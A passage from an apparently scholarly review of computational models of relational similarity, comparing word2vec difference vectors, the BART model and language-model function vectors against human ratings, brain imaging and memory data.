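In 2017, Chen and colleagues compared the same ratings with the cosines of difference vectors. People's average rating was 5.44 for analogies between the first and second pairs, 5.43 for those between the second and third, and 2.99 for those between the first and third. The cosines from word2vec and GloVe did not differ significantly among the three kinds of analogy (p = .31 and .79). They concluded that the vectors did not reproduce the violations of the triangle inequality, and that better word vectors could not overcome the problem. In 2020, Peterson and colleagues made the milder claim that other vectors alone might have difficulty overcoming it.

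The geometry doesn't make this failure inevitable. If the angle from x to y is a and the angle from y to z is b, the angle from x to z can be as large as a + b, or 180° if that is smaller. The table shows the lowest possible cosine between x and z when the other two cosines are equal.

| First two cosines | Lowest possible third cosine |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.82 |
| 0.5 | −0.50 |
| 0.7 | −0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.62 |

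A cosine of 0.3 is an angle of about 72.5°, and two such angles add up to 145°, which has a cosine of −0.82. The triangle inequality therefore puts little limit on the third cosine unless the first two are well above 0.7. Cosines that high are probably uncommon, even between good analogies. If the noise in each difference vector is as large as the shared component, the expected cosine is 0.5.

A single fixed vector can represent two relations at once. If one axis stands for care and another for parent and offspring, nurse:patient is (1, 0), frog:tadpole is (0, 1), and mother:baby, which has both relations, is (1, 1). Mother:baby has a cosine of 0.71 with each of the other two pairs, which have a cosine of 0 with each other. The angles are 45°, 45° and 90°, so the triangle inequality holds with equality.

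Whether these vectors match the human ratings depends on how cosines translate into ratings. Suppose people give about 6 to a pair of relations with a cosine of 0.71 and about 2.5 to a pair with a cosine of 0. The lower figure is realistic, since comparisons between different relation types averaged 2.70 in the earlier experiment. These ratings are close to those for the nurse triad and would fail the product test, even though the vectors satisfy the triangle inequality. A failure is therefore evidence against fixed vectors combined with Shepard's law, not against fixed vectors alone.

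The geometry allowed the right pattern, so word2vec and GloVe must have failed to produce it for other reasons. One triad illustrates a likely cause. People rated the similarity of lawyer:books and chemist:beakers at 5.80, and gave the same rating to chemist:beakers and librarian:books, but rated lawyer:books and librarian:books at only 2.65. A lawyer uses books, whereas a librarian also looks after them. But both difference vectors contain the vector for *books*, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The Euclidean distance between these two relations therefore depends only on how similar the vectors for *lawyer* and *librarian* are, and the cosine is likely to be high for the same reason. Word similarity would affect the measure in this way even if people's ratings never violated the triangle inequality.

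### Pairs with several relations

Peterson and colleagues conclude that one fixed vector may omit or average some of the relations a word pair can have. They call this an "insurmountable modeling limitation" for word vectors that ignore context. They accept that their results do not rule out a model that keeps one point per word but works out the relation from the context.

Separating word senses would help with some comparisons, since a *pitcher* can be a player or a jug. It would not help with mother:baby, because both words have the same sense in the two analogies and only the relation changes.

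Another solution is to keep the vectors and give up the symmetric measure. One simple choice is to ask how much of the first pair's relation is present in the second:

(r1 · r2) / |r1|²

With the vectors above, nurse:patient followed by mother:baby scores 1, because mother:baby has everything that nurse:patient has. In the reverse order, the comparison scores 0.5, because nurse:patient lacks half of what mother:baby has. The rule predicts higher ratings when the pair with fewer relations comes first. This agrees with Peterson and colleagues' explanations for angry:smile, hairdresser:comb and animal:pig, which all got higher ratings when they came before a pair with an extra relation.

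A more thorough solution is to compute new word vectors for each context, as language models do. The vectors for *exhausted* and *run* could then depend on whether *angry* and *smile* came first. This would produce order effects, and it could also produce violations of the triangle inequality, since mother:baby would have one vector next to nurse:patient and another next to frog:tadpole. But these vectors don't necessarily change in the way people's interpretations do. Liu and colleagues found that language models' vectors for words inside a complete analogy predicted people's ratings less well than GloVe's fixed vectors did.

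### Density and conditional probability

A third approach keeps one point per item but adds information about the surrounding space. In 1978 Carol Krumhansl proposed adding a correction for how crowded the region around each point is:

d′(x, y) = d(x, y) + a δ(x) + b δ(y)

where δ(x) is the density of points around x, and a and b are weights. If a and b differ, d′(x, y) differs from d′(y, x) whenever one item has more close neighbours than the other. For relations, δ would measure how many other word pairs have similar difference vectors.

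The correction can't explain the triads, though. Going from x to z through y adds (a + b) δ(y) to the length of the detour, which makes the triangle inequality easier to satisfy if the weights are positive. Krumhansl accounted for such cases separately, suggesting that people compare items only on the dimensions the items share, such as politics for Cuba and Russia. Yearsley and colleagues object that this provides no way to predict when people will do so or which dimensions they will use.

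Conditional probability can replace distance. In *Topics in Semantic Representation*, Griffiths, Steyvers and Tenenbaum represent a word's meaning by its probabilities under a set of topics. They applied the model to word associations, in which people write down the first word that comes to mind after a cue. *Asteroid* leads to *belt* and *belt* leads to *buckle*, but *asteroid* doesn't lead to *buckle*. The probability of one word given another need not be symmetric or obey the triangle inequality.

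Nematzadeh, Meylan and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating Vector-Space Models of Word Representation*, asked whether word2vec and GloVe could do the same if they replaced the cosine with

p(w2 | w1) = exp(w2 · w1) / Σ exp(wj · w1)

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. They compared the ratio of the two directions, p(w2 | w1) / p(w1 | w2), with the same ratio in people's associations. For GloVe the two correlated at .32 after training on 8 million words of school texts and at .48 after training on about 6 billion words. Word2vec never got above .20, while the topic model reached .49 with only the small collection of texts.

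The new formula did not help with the triangle inequality. When the first two associations in a chain were strong, the third was often close to zero for people, as with *asteroid* and *buckle*. The topic model and plain co-occurrence counts reproduced this, but word2vec and GloVe gave no low values for the third association.

Jones, Gruenenfelder and Recchia (2011), in *In Defense of Spatial Models of Lexical Semantics*, doubt that word associations can test the triangle inequality. Two words such as *asteroid* and *buckle* may have some similarity even if nobody writes one in response to the other. When Jones and colleagues kept only the 80,212 chains in which people had produced all three associations, the strength of the third tended to rise with that of the other two (r = .42).

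They also showed that a symmetric space can produce asymmetric answers if the model includes a step for choosing a response. In one of their spaces, *baby* was the 22nd closest word to *stork*, but *stork* was only the 9,279th closest to *baby*. Dividing each similarity by the total for all competing words makes *baby* a likely response to *stork*, and *stork* a very unlikely response to *baby*. With this rule, two of their three spaces predicted the direction of people's asymmetries about as well as the topic model did. The third, from latent semantic analysis, did no better than chance.

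All this work on associations concerns single words, and it may not apply to relations. Competition makes sense when a person completes an analogy, because they choose among many words. But a person who rates two pairs already on the screen isn't choosing between word pairs, so it is less clear why the neighbours of a difference vector should affect the rating.

### One number for each pair

In Tversky's feature model, Krumhansl's density model and the conditional probabilities from word vectors, the effect of swapping two items depends only on the difference between two numbers, one for each item. For Tversky the number is the total weight of the item's features, for Krumhansl it is the item's density, and for word vectors it is the logarithm of the sum in the formula for conditional probability. If this holds for relations, a word pair should tend to get higher similarity ratings in the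 same position, first or second, whatever pair it is compared with.

Nine word pairs appear twice in Peterson and colleagues' list of significant order effects, with a different partner each time, and each of the nine got higher ratings in the same position both times. Quarter:pennies got higher ratings when it came first, with both poem:verses and words:letters. House:roof got higher ratings when it came second, with both tree:branch and circus:clown. As a rough check, if the better position had nothing to do with the individual pair, all nine would agree about once in 500 tries.

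Nine pairs are a small sample, and the list leaves out the 425 comparisons without a significant effect. But the pattern favours models that keep a fixed vector for each word pair and add something to the measure. If the relation people saw in a pair depended mainly on the pair next to it, house:roof could easily have scored higher in second position with tree:branch but in first position with circus:clown.

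## Relation vectors learned from examples

Subtracting one word2vec vector from another reduces 600 numbers to 300, so a difference vector keeps only part of what the two word vectors contain. The uneven fit with human ratings might come from the subtraction, and the word vectors themselves might still contain what people use to compare relations. Researchers have tested this by training a program on the vectors of both words, with labelled examples of each relation, to learn which numbers matter. The program turns any word pair into a relation vector, and researchers can compare relation vectors by cosine, as they do difference vectors.

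### How BART learns a relation

The model with the most evidence behind it is Bayesian Analogy with Relational Transformations (BART), which Lu, Wu and Holyoak describe in *Emergence of analogy from relation learning* (2019). It is unrelated to the well-known language model also called BART. The model learns each of the 79 subtypes in the SemEval relation norms separately, using the 20 most typical word pairs as positive examples and 64 to 74 pairs from other relation types as negative examples. Training has three stages.

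In the first stage, BART subtracts the second word's vector from the first's and sorts the 300 differences from largest to smallest. It then adds to each word's vector a copy of its entries rearranged in that order, giving each word 600 entries.

Ranking addresses the problem that pairs of opposites differ in different respects. In the earlier toy space of age, mood and texture, the steps for old:young, happy:sad and smooth:rough were at right angles to one another. Sorting the values in each step from largest to smallest turns all three into (2, 0, 0).

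Sorting the differences also lets a rule give the same result for a pair in either word order. The differences for young:old are (−2, 0, 0), which sort to (0, 0, −2). Subtracting the last sorted difference from the first gives 2 for both old:young and young:old, and a small number for any pair of close synonyms. No fixed weighting of the unsorted differences can do this, because swapping the words reverses the sign of every difference and therefore of the weighted sum.

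In the second stage, BART selects entries by fitting a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability, to the 600 differences. A penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero, and BART keeps the entries with nonzero weights, 127 on average. Only about 16% of these are ranked entries, but BART selected ranked entries most often for CONTRAST and SIMILAR, the two types where the order of the words matters least.

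In the third stage, BART fits another logistic regression, this time with separate weights for the two words' selected entries:

P(relation | pair) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w · f))

Here f contains the selected entries of both words, and w contains the weights. With only 20 correct examples, many sets of weights fit them about equally well. BART (the B stands for "Bayesian") therefore estimates a probability distribution over the weights, starting from the second-stage weights, and averages its predictions over that distribution.

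After learning all 79 subtypes, BART can assign any pair of words 79 probabilities, one for each subtype. These probabilities form the pair's relation vector. The vectors below are invented and have only three entries.

| Word pair | Synonym | Opposite | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot:cold | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| rich:poor | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| injury:pain | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The cosine between hot:cold and rich:poor is 0.99, and the cosine between hot:cold and injury:pain is 0.37. The vectors consist of probabilities, which are never negative, so their cosine is never negative either. A synonym pair and its reversal therefore can't have opposite vectors.

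Ichien, Lu and Holyoak (2022), in *Predicting Patterns of Similarity Among Abstract Semantic Relations*, added two steps. One was to raise every probability to the fifth power before comparing vectors, so that the most probable relations dominate. A probability of 0.9 becomes 0.59, and one of 0.5 becomes 0.03. In the example, the cosine between hot:cold and injury:pain falls from 0.37 to almost zero.

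BART also received extra training to separate SIMILAR from CONTRAST. It repeated the third stage for the subtypes of SIMILAR, with 40 pairs of opposites as the only wrong examples, and did the reverse for CONTRAST. The stated reason is that children learn about synonyms and antonyms in elementary school. The extra training also targets a known weakness of word vectors, which place opposites almost as close together as synonyms.

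### Typicality and the training pairs

Lu and colleagues first tested whether BART's probabilities ranked the word pairs within each subtype in the same order as people's typicality scores. The average rank correlation was 0.81 for BART and 0.34 for difference vectors. They estimate that inconsistency in the human scores limits the correlation to about 0.83, so BART appears close to that limit.

But the test included the 20 pairs that BART had trained on, which were the most typical ones. For a subtype with 40 pairs, a program that listed those 20 first in random order, then the other 20 in random order, would have an expected rank correlation of 0.75 with the human order. Most of the 0.81 could therefore come from knowing which pairs were training examples.

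BART's results with fewer examples are better evidence. Lu and colleagues report that it clearly outperformed difference vectors with just four correct examples. Memorising the four most typical pairs out of 40 would give a correlation of only about 0.27, below the 0.34 from difference vectors. So BART learned something about pairs it had not seen, though the headline figure doesn't measure how much.

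### The UCLA Verbal Analogy Test

Lu and colleagues wrote 80 analogy problems with mostly new pairs, 20 for each of four relations. The solver sees A:B and a third word, C, and chooses between two words to complete the second pair. The wrong answer is also closely related to C, so it is hard to succeed by picking a word near C.

| Relation | First pair | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
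| Category | insect:bee | fish:halibut | fish:water |
| Function | drive:car | burn:wood | burn:fire |
| Opposite | love:hate | rich:poor | rich:wealthy |
| Synonym | easy:simple | sad:unhappy | sad:happy |

BART and difference vectors each chose the pair whose vector had the higher cosine with the vector for A:B. BART got 84% right, difference vectors 69%, and 57 people recruited online 84%, compared with 50% for guessing.

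BART's accuracy ranged from 70% to 95% across the four relations, compared with 55% to 80% for difference vectors and 81% to 86% for people. It did about as well as people on categories, functions and synonyms but worse on opposites, so the 70% must be its score on opposites. Lu and colleagues suspect that BART confused opposites with similar words because it had learned each relation in isolation. Opposites can be similar in meaning, as *friend* and *enemy* are both social roles. These scores predate the extra training introduced in 2022 to address the problem.

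Lu and colleagues stress that 94% of the test's word pairs did not appear in the training norms. That makes the result much stronger evidence than the typicality scores, but the figure counts pairs, not words. The norms contain bird:robin, weapon:spear and vegetable:carrot, and the test contains bird:wren, weapon:pistol and vegetable:cabbage. Both possible answers begin with the same word, so the choice depends entirely on the last one. BART could often solve the category problems by detecting that *pigeon* looks like a member of some category and *nest* doesn't, a shortcut that also helped the classifiers of Vylomova and colleagues.

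The supplement, *Formal Description of BART Model* (Lu, Wu and Holyoak, 2019), reports how accuracy changed when parts of BART were removed or altered. Accuracy fell by about 20% without the Bayesian stage, or with a starting point that ignored the second stage. It fell by 9% without the ranked entries and by 24% without the unranked ones. An ordinary neural network with ten hidden units, trained on the same examples, scored 51%, no better than guessing. So accuracy depended heavily on how the model used the labels.

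In another check, Lu and colleagues rotated all the word vectors together, which does not change the cosines between difference vectors but lowered BART's accuracy by 10%. They conclude that the original word2vec axes are especially useful for learning relations. That may be true, since both the sorting and the selection depend on the axes. But they describe only one random rotation, and 10% of this test is about eight problems.

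BART can also reverse a relation without new examples, because it has separate weights for the two words and can swap them. On the problem sight:blindness::money:?, it wrongly chose *finance* over *poverty* until Lu and colleagues added the reversed relations to its vectors. The same change made it choose *wolf* over *cat* for pig:boar::dog:?. These are two selected examples, so they don't show how often reversal helps.

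### Arranging word pairs by relation

The analogy test only requires choosing the better match of two pairs, so Ichien and colleagues used the multi-arrangement task to get graded judgments of relational similarity. Each student saw up to 20 word pairs at once, silently identified the relation in each, and dragged the pairs around a circular area so that pairs with similar relations were close together. The program then chose new sets of pairs, favouring those for which it had collected the least information, and this continued for up to 20 minutes. Nearly every student provided a distance for all 351 comparisons among 27 word pairs.

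In the first experiment, 95 students arranged word pairs from SIMILAR, CONTRAST and CAUSE-PURPOSE. In the second, 94 other students arranged pairs from CLASS-INCLUSION, PART-WHOLE and SPACE-TIME. Each experiment used three subtypes per type and three pairs per subtype, such as childhood:toys, girlhood:dolls and infancy:pacifier.

The students' arrangements only partly matched the taxonomy. In the first experiment, they separated the three types and most of the subtypes. In the second, they put the CLASS-INCLUSION pairs in one group with no clear divisions, treating weapon:spear and tool:hammer as much the same relation although they belong to different subtypes. The students kept the SPACE-TIME subtypes separate and saw little in common between mine:coal and bank:river.

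Ichien and colleagues compared the average distances with three models, all of which started from the same word2vec vectors. The first joined the two word vectors of each pair end to end and took the cosine between the joined vectors. This model does not represent the relation between the words in a pair, because for pairs A:B and C:D it just averages the similarity of A to C and of B to D when the vectors have length one. The second used difference vectors, and the third was BART.

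| Model | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Joined word vectors | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| Difference vectors | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| BART | 0.57 | 0.79 |

Difference vectors predicted the students' judgments less well than plain word similarity did. To see what each relational model added, Ichien and colleagues removed the part of the judgments that the joined vectors could predict and correlated each model with the rest. The correlations in the first and second experiments were −0.16 and 0.00 for difference vectors, and 0.44 and 0.57 for BART. Difference vectors therefore did not improve on the joined-vector baseline for all six relation types combined. Chen and colleagues' rating experiment lacked this baseline.

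The formula for the dot product of two difference vectors helps explain why:

(B − A) · (D − C) = A·C + B·D − A·D − B·C

The joined vectors use the first two terms. The last two subtract the similarities between words in different positions. For two synonym pairs such as car:auto and kid:child, all four terms are nearly equal, so they almost cancel out. This would explain the near-zero correlation in the first experiment, where two of the three types were SIMILAR and CONTRAST.

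Word similarity may have been unusually useful for these particular words. *Childhood*, *girlhood* and *infancy* are close in meaning, as are *toys* and *dolls*, so a student could have grouped those pairs without thinking about their relation. The remaining correlation for BART is therefore the more informative figure.

### What BART's advantage depends on

The 54 pairs in these experiments were among the most typical in the SemEval norms, so BART had probably trained on nearly all of them. Ichien and colleagues argue that this overlap is less serious than it sounds, because BART was trained to label pairs, not to judge how similar two pairs are. But if BART learned to give car:auto and kid:child a high probability of being synonyms, it also learned to give them similar relation vectors.

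They therefore trained BART again without any of the test pairs. After accounting for word similarity, its correlation with the students' judgments fell from 0.44 to 0.24 in the first experiment and from 0.57 to 0.40 in the second. The share of variance that BART uniquely explained fell from 19% to 6% and from 33% to 16%. Some of the drop may have come from removing the best training examples rather than from losing memorised answers. BART still predicted something that word similarity and difference vectors did not. The remaining training pairs may have contained words from the test pairs, as big:small shares a word with big:large.

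BART's lead also depended on particular steps. The table gives its plain correlation with the judgments when one step is removed at a time, with the test pairs still in its training data.

| Version | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full BART | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| No fifth power | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| No extra training on SIMILAR and CONTRAST | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| No ranked entries | 0.14 | 0.64 |
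| No Bayesian stage (and so no extra training) | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| Joined word vectors, for comparison | 0.39 | 0.60 |

Without the fifth power, BART did worse than joined word vectors in both experiments. Without the extra training, it did worse in the first, which tested SIMILAR and CONTRAST. Removing the ranked entries also hurt BART's performance more in the first experiment, as one would expect if ranking helps with relations that have no fixed direction or dimension.

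The power has varied between studies. Lu and colleagues did not apply a power for the analogy test, a later brain-imaging study used the third power, and Ichien and colleagues used the fifth. Emphasising the most probable relations is reasonable, but the power needs to be fixed in advance on other data because changing it can move a correlation from 0.41 to 0.79.

Ichien and colleagues also asked whether some people judge relations more like BART than others do. The students took a short version of Raven's matrices, a reasoning test in which people complete visual patterns. Those with higher scores separated the relation types more clearly in their arrangements (correlations of 0.36 and 0.41). Scores on a test of verbal knowledge also correlated with clearer separation, but the link was less consistent after accounting for the Raven's scores.

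Across both experiments, students' Raven's scores correlated at 0.25 with how well BART fit their own arrangements, but were unrelated to the fit of joined vectors or difference vectors (−0.04 for each). Carelessness among low scorers probably does not explain this, because it should have lowered the fit of the joined vectors too. The correlation is small, accounting for about 6% of the variation between students. The instruction to identify each relation first may also have encouraged students to work the way BART does.

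### Brain activity and memory

*Distributed Code for Semantic Relations Predicts Neural Similarity during Analogical Reasoning* (Chiang, Peng and colleagues, 2021) compared how well the same three models predicted brain activity. Sixteen people in a scanner judged whether two word pairs, shown one after the other, had the same relation. The 144 pairs were typical examples from the SemEval norms, again from SIMILAR, CONTRAST and CAUSE-PURPOSE.

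People's judgments were correct 82.2% of the time and BART's 82.3%. Difference vectors were 57.6% accurate and joined word vectors 58.3%. Each model's threshold for a "yes" judgment was set to maximise its accuracy. BART matched people on SIMILAR (80% against 78%) and CONTRAST (90% against 87%) but not on CAUSE-PURPOSE (71% against 82%). Chiang and colleagues suggest that people have a deeper understanding of causes.

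The researchers then compared the brain activity patterns recorded while people read the first pair. If a brain region represents relations, pairs with similar relations should produce similar patterns there. BART's distances correlated with the distances between patterns in the left superior parietal lobe and a neighbouring groove, at the upper back of the brain. In no region did pattern distances correlate significantly with those from joined vectors, difference vectors, or a simple model that recorded only which of the three types a pair belonged to. While people compared the two pairs, activity in a wider network on the left side of the brain varied with BART's distance between them. This network included frontal areas that earlier studies had linked to analogy.

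The most interesting of these results is that the simple type model yielded no significant region, which suggests that the brain patterns reflected finer differences than a label for each type could capture. But BART trains on typical pairs from the norms, and Chiang and colleagues don't describe holding any out. With 16 people, the study may also have missed a weak effect for the type model.

*Analogy-Related Information Can Be Accessed by Simple Addition and Subtraction* reports that adding and subtracting brain activity patterns, much as the parallelogram rule does with word vectors, gave access to some information about analogies even though participants only read isolated words. This contrasts with the result from Chiang and colleagues but doesn't contradict it, because patterns for single words can contain this information even if people use something else when they compare relations.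 It does mean that the lack of a result for difference vectors in one study doesn't prove that the brain contains nothing like them.

Memory errors provide evidence that does not depend on BART or its training. Popov and colleagues build on an earlier experiment in which people studied a list of word pairs and were later asked which pairs they had seen. After studying waiter:restaurant and teacher:school, people were more likely to wrongly believe they had also seen doctor:hospital. The effect grew with the number of examples of the relation they had studied. Rankings of relational similarity predicted the strength of the effect for particular pairs, but rankings of word similarity did not once the other measures were taken into account. This is hard to explain unless people store something about the relation itself, apart from the words.

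### The ratings of 2017 again

In *Predicting Human Judgments of Relational Similarity* (2022), Snefjella, Ichien and colleagues used the ratings collected by Chen and colleagues to compare BART with word2vec and three language models (BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2). Because a language model's vectors depend on context, they put each pair into the sentence "A is related to B", took the vectors for A and B at every layer, and subtracted one from the other as usual.

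The table gives each model's correlation with the ratings over all comparisons together. For the language models, this is the correlation at the best layer.

| Model | Correlation |
|---|---|
| BART | 0.46 |
| GPT-2 (layer 28 of 36) | 0.34 |
| BERT (layer 7 of 12) | 0.27 |
| RoBERTa (layer 6 of 12) | 0.22 |

Word2vec's difference vectors did worse than all of these, though only a few layers of RoBERTa beat them. This choice of layer favours the language models, but BART still outperformed them. The fifth power does not fully explain BART's lead, because fitting flexible curves to the language models' distances did not close the gap.

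However, every rated word pair came from the SemEval norms, and Snefjella and colleagues don't mention removing the rated pairs from BART's training. If BART trained on the 20 most typical pairs of each subtype, as before, then about half of the rated pairs were among its correct examples. None of the language models had this advantage. Ichien and colleagues found a drop when they held out the test pairs, so it is unclear whether BART would still beat GPT-2 on these ratings if it hadn't trained on any of the rated pairs.

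The UCLA Verbal Analogy Test is less affected, since few of its pairs come from the norms. On this test, GPT-2's best layer got 80% right and its layers averaged 70%, about the same as word2vec. BERT and RoBERTa averaged 66%. Some GPT-2 layers beat BART on opposites and synonyms, and one BERT layer beat it on opposites, but the best layer varied by relation and no layer beat BART overall.

These three language models are small and old. Snefjella and colleagues point out that they could not test larger ones such as GPT-3, and that a different sentence might have produced better vectors. The result also applies only to relation vectors computed by subtracting one word's vector from another's, and a language model can represent a relation elsewhere.

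### Function vectors

One such place is in a language model's attention heads, the components that gather information from earlier words in a text. When a prompt contains several pairs such as new:old and short:long, followed by *rich*, the model tends to continue with *poor*. In 2023 Eric Todd and co-workers found that about ten heads carry most of what the model has picked up about the task, and they extracted this as a single vector. Kang, Wu and Lu (2026), in *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-Tuned Function Vectors*, describe the procedure:

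1. Run the model on prompts whose examples all share a relation, and record each head's average activity.
2. Run it on prompts with the answers shuffled, so that the examples have no relation in common.
3. In the shuffled prompts, replace one head's activity with its average from the proper prompts, and measure how much more probable the correct answer becomes. Repeat this for every head.
4. Add up the average activity of the heads that made the most difference.

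The sum is the function vector for that relation. Adding it to the model's activity at a middle layer makes the model apply the relation without any examples in the prompt. Given only *rich* and the function vector for opposites, the model becomes more likely to answer *poor*.

Kang and colleagues then improved these vectors with a little training. They adjusted only the numbers in the function vector, not the language model, to make the correct answers more probable. For the SemEval norms, which have few pairs per subtype, they extracted one function vector for each of the ten relation types and tuned a copy for each subtype on ten pairs. On pairs not used in training, the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J had the right word among its top five answers 9% of the time without a function vector, 30% with the original vectors and 61% with the tuned ones.

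Kang and colleagues compared the models with people using the arrangements that Ichien and colleagues had collected. Kang and colleagues gave the model a word pair followed by a blank and measured the activity of its attention heads one layer after inserting the function vector. The table gives the correlation between the resulting distances and people's for the first and second experiments.

| Model | No function vector | Function vector | Tuned function vector |
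|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.57 / 0.58 | 0.78 / 0.73 | 0.81 / 0.82 |
| GPT-J | 0.42 / 0.61 | 0.78 / 0.67 | 0.79 / 0.83 |
| LLaMa-2 | 0.69 / 0.73 | 0.82 / 0.66 | 0.85 / 0.75 |
| LLaMa-3.1 | 0.67 / 0.62 | 0.81 / 0.65 | 0.86 / 0.75 |

Without function vectors or any training on labelled relations, LLaMa-2 reached 0.69 and 0.73, far above the 0.04 and 0.35 of word2vec's difference vectors, and it beat BART in the first experiment. Liu and colleagues had found that language models' internal vectors for single words predicted ratings poorly. The attention activity after a whole word pair seems to contain much more information about the relation.

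The gains from function vectors are harder to interpret. Kang and colleagues describe the activity with the original function vectors as tightly grouped by relation type, which suggests they added to each word pair the function vector for that pair's own relation. If so, the added vectors effectively gave the model the relation labels, and pairs with the same label would look alike because they had received the same vector.

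The correlations fit this reading. The original function vectors distinguish only types. In the first experiment, where students kept the three types apart, these vectors brought all four models' correlations to about 0.8. In the second, where students did not treat SPACE-TIME as one group, the vectors helped much less and lowered LLaMa-2's correlation from 0.73 to 0.66. The tuned vectors, which distinguish subtypes, improved most on the originals in the second experiment. A model given only each pair's type and subtype might do nearly as well, and it would be the right baseline for these figures.

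The test pairs may also have been used in training. Kang and colleagues state that training and test pairs did not overlap in the tasks where the model had to supply a word, but they don't say this about the similarity test. They set aside only three to five pairs per subtype, so unless they also excluded the pairs that the students had arranged, most of those pairs would have been used to make or tune the function vectors.

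Kang and colleagues' work on analogies avoids both problems. The model had to infer the relation from a word pair. Given blindness:sight, it estimated how well each of 118 tuned function vectors explained the step from one word to the other, and it used these estimates to combine the vectors into a new one. The researchers then inserted this vector into the model to complete the analogy with *poverty*. The approach is similar to BART's, which also represents a new relation as a combination of familiar ones.

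On 40 analogies between distant subjects, whose word pairs were not in the training data, GPT-J's top five answers included the right word 61% of the time with the mixture and 42.5% without it. For LLaMa-3.1, the figures were 74% and 57.5%. On 374 questions in the style of American entrance exams, the mixture raised GPT-J's score from 33% to 49% and LLaMa-3.1's from 53% to 59%. It brought no consistent gain on analogies within one subject, such as furnace:coal::woodstove:wood, which can usually be solved by association alone. LLaMa-3.1's results varied by about ten percentage points between training runs, so its six-point gain on the exam questions is uncertain.

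### Distance in a space that people have labelled

BART's success suggests that word2vec's vectors contain more information about relations than the differences between the vectors capture. The evidence comes mainly from the tests with new pairs, where BART got 84% on the analogy test and kept some of its advantage on the students' arrangements. BART has no information about the words in these pairs except their vectors, so it can only use regularities in those vectors.

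This differs from the claim that the distance between relations can be read directly from vectors learned from text. BART still compares pairs by cosine, but in a space with an axis for each of 79 relations that people had defined and illustrated with examples. Without those labels, the word vectors don't indicate that the small difference between *hot* and *cold* matters more than everything the words share. Even the labels were not enough to separate SIMILAR from CONTRAST until Ichien and colleagues specifically set BART up to distinguish them.

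The labels also come from the same taxonomy as the tests. Bejar and colleagues' types supplied the axes of BART's space, the word pairs Chen and colleagues' participants rated, and the design of the arrangement experiments. A model trained on that taxonomy starts with the distinctions the experimenters chose to test. The students did not always follow the taxonomy, and BART still fit them well, which counts in its favour. But Lu and colleagues acknowledge that BART has been tested only on the general kinds of relation it was trained on. An analogy such as one:five::soloist:quintet depends on a relation so specific that BART would need many more examples.

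People could plausibly learn some relations from labelled examples. Children get labelled examples of opposites and synonyms at school, and 20 examples is a modest number. It is less plausible that anyone taught them the differences between the 79 subtypes, and BART doesn't explain how people might discover those categories without a teacher.

BART also can't reproduce the order effects that Peterson and colleagues found, because it too represents each word pair as one fixed vector and compares these vectors using a symmetric measure.

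Holding out word pairs tests whether a model has learned a relation. Testing whether its space works for relations in general would require holding out whole subtypes. For example, researchers could train BART on 70 subtypes and check whether its distances still match people's judgments about pairs from the other nine. Every test of difference vectors is already of this kind, because they aren't trained on any relations.
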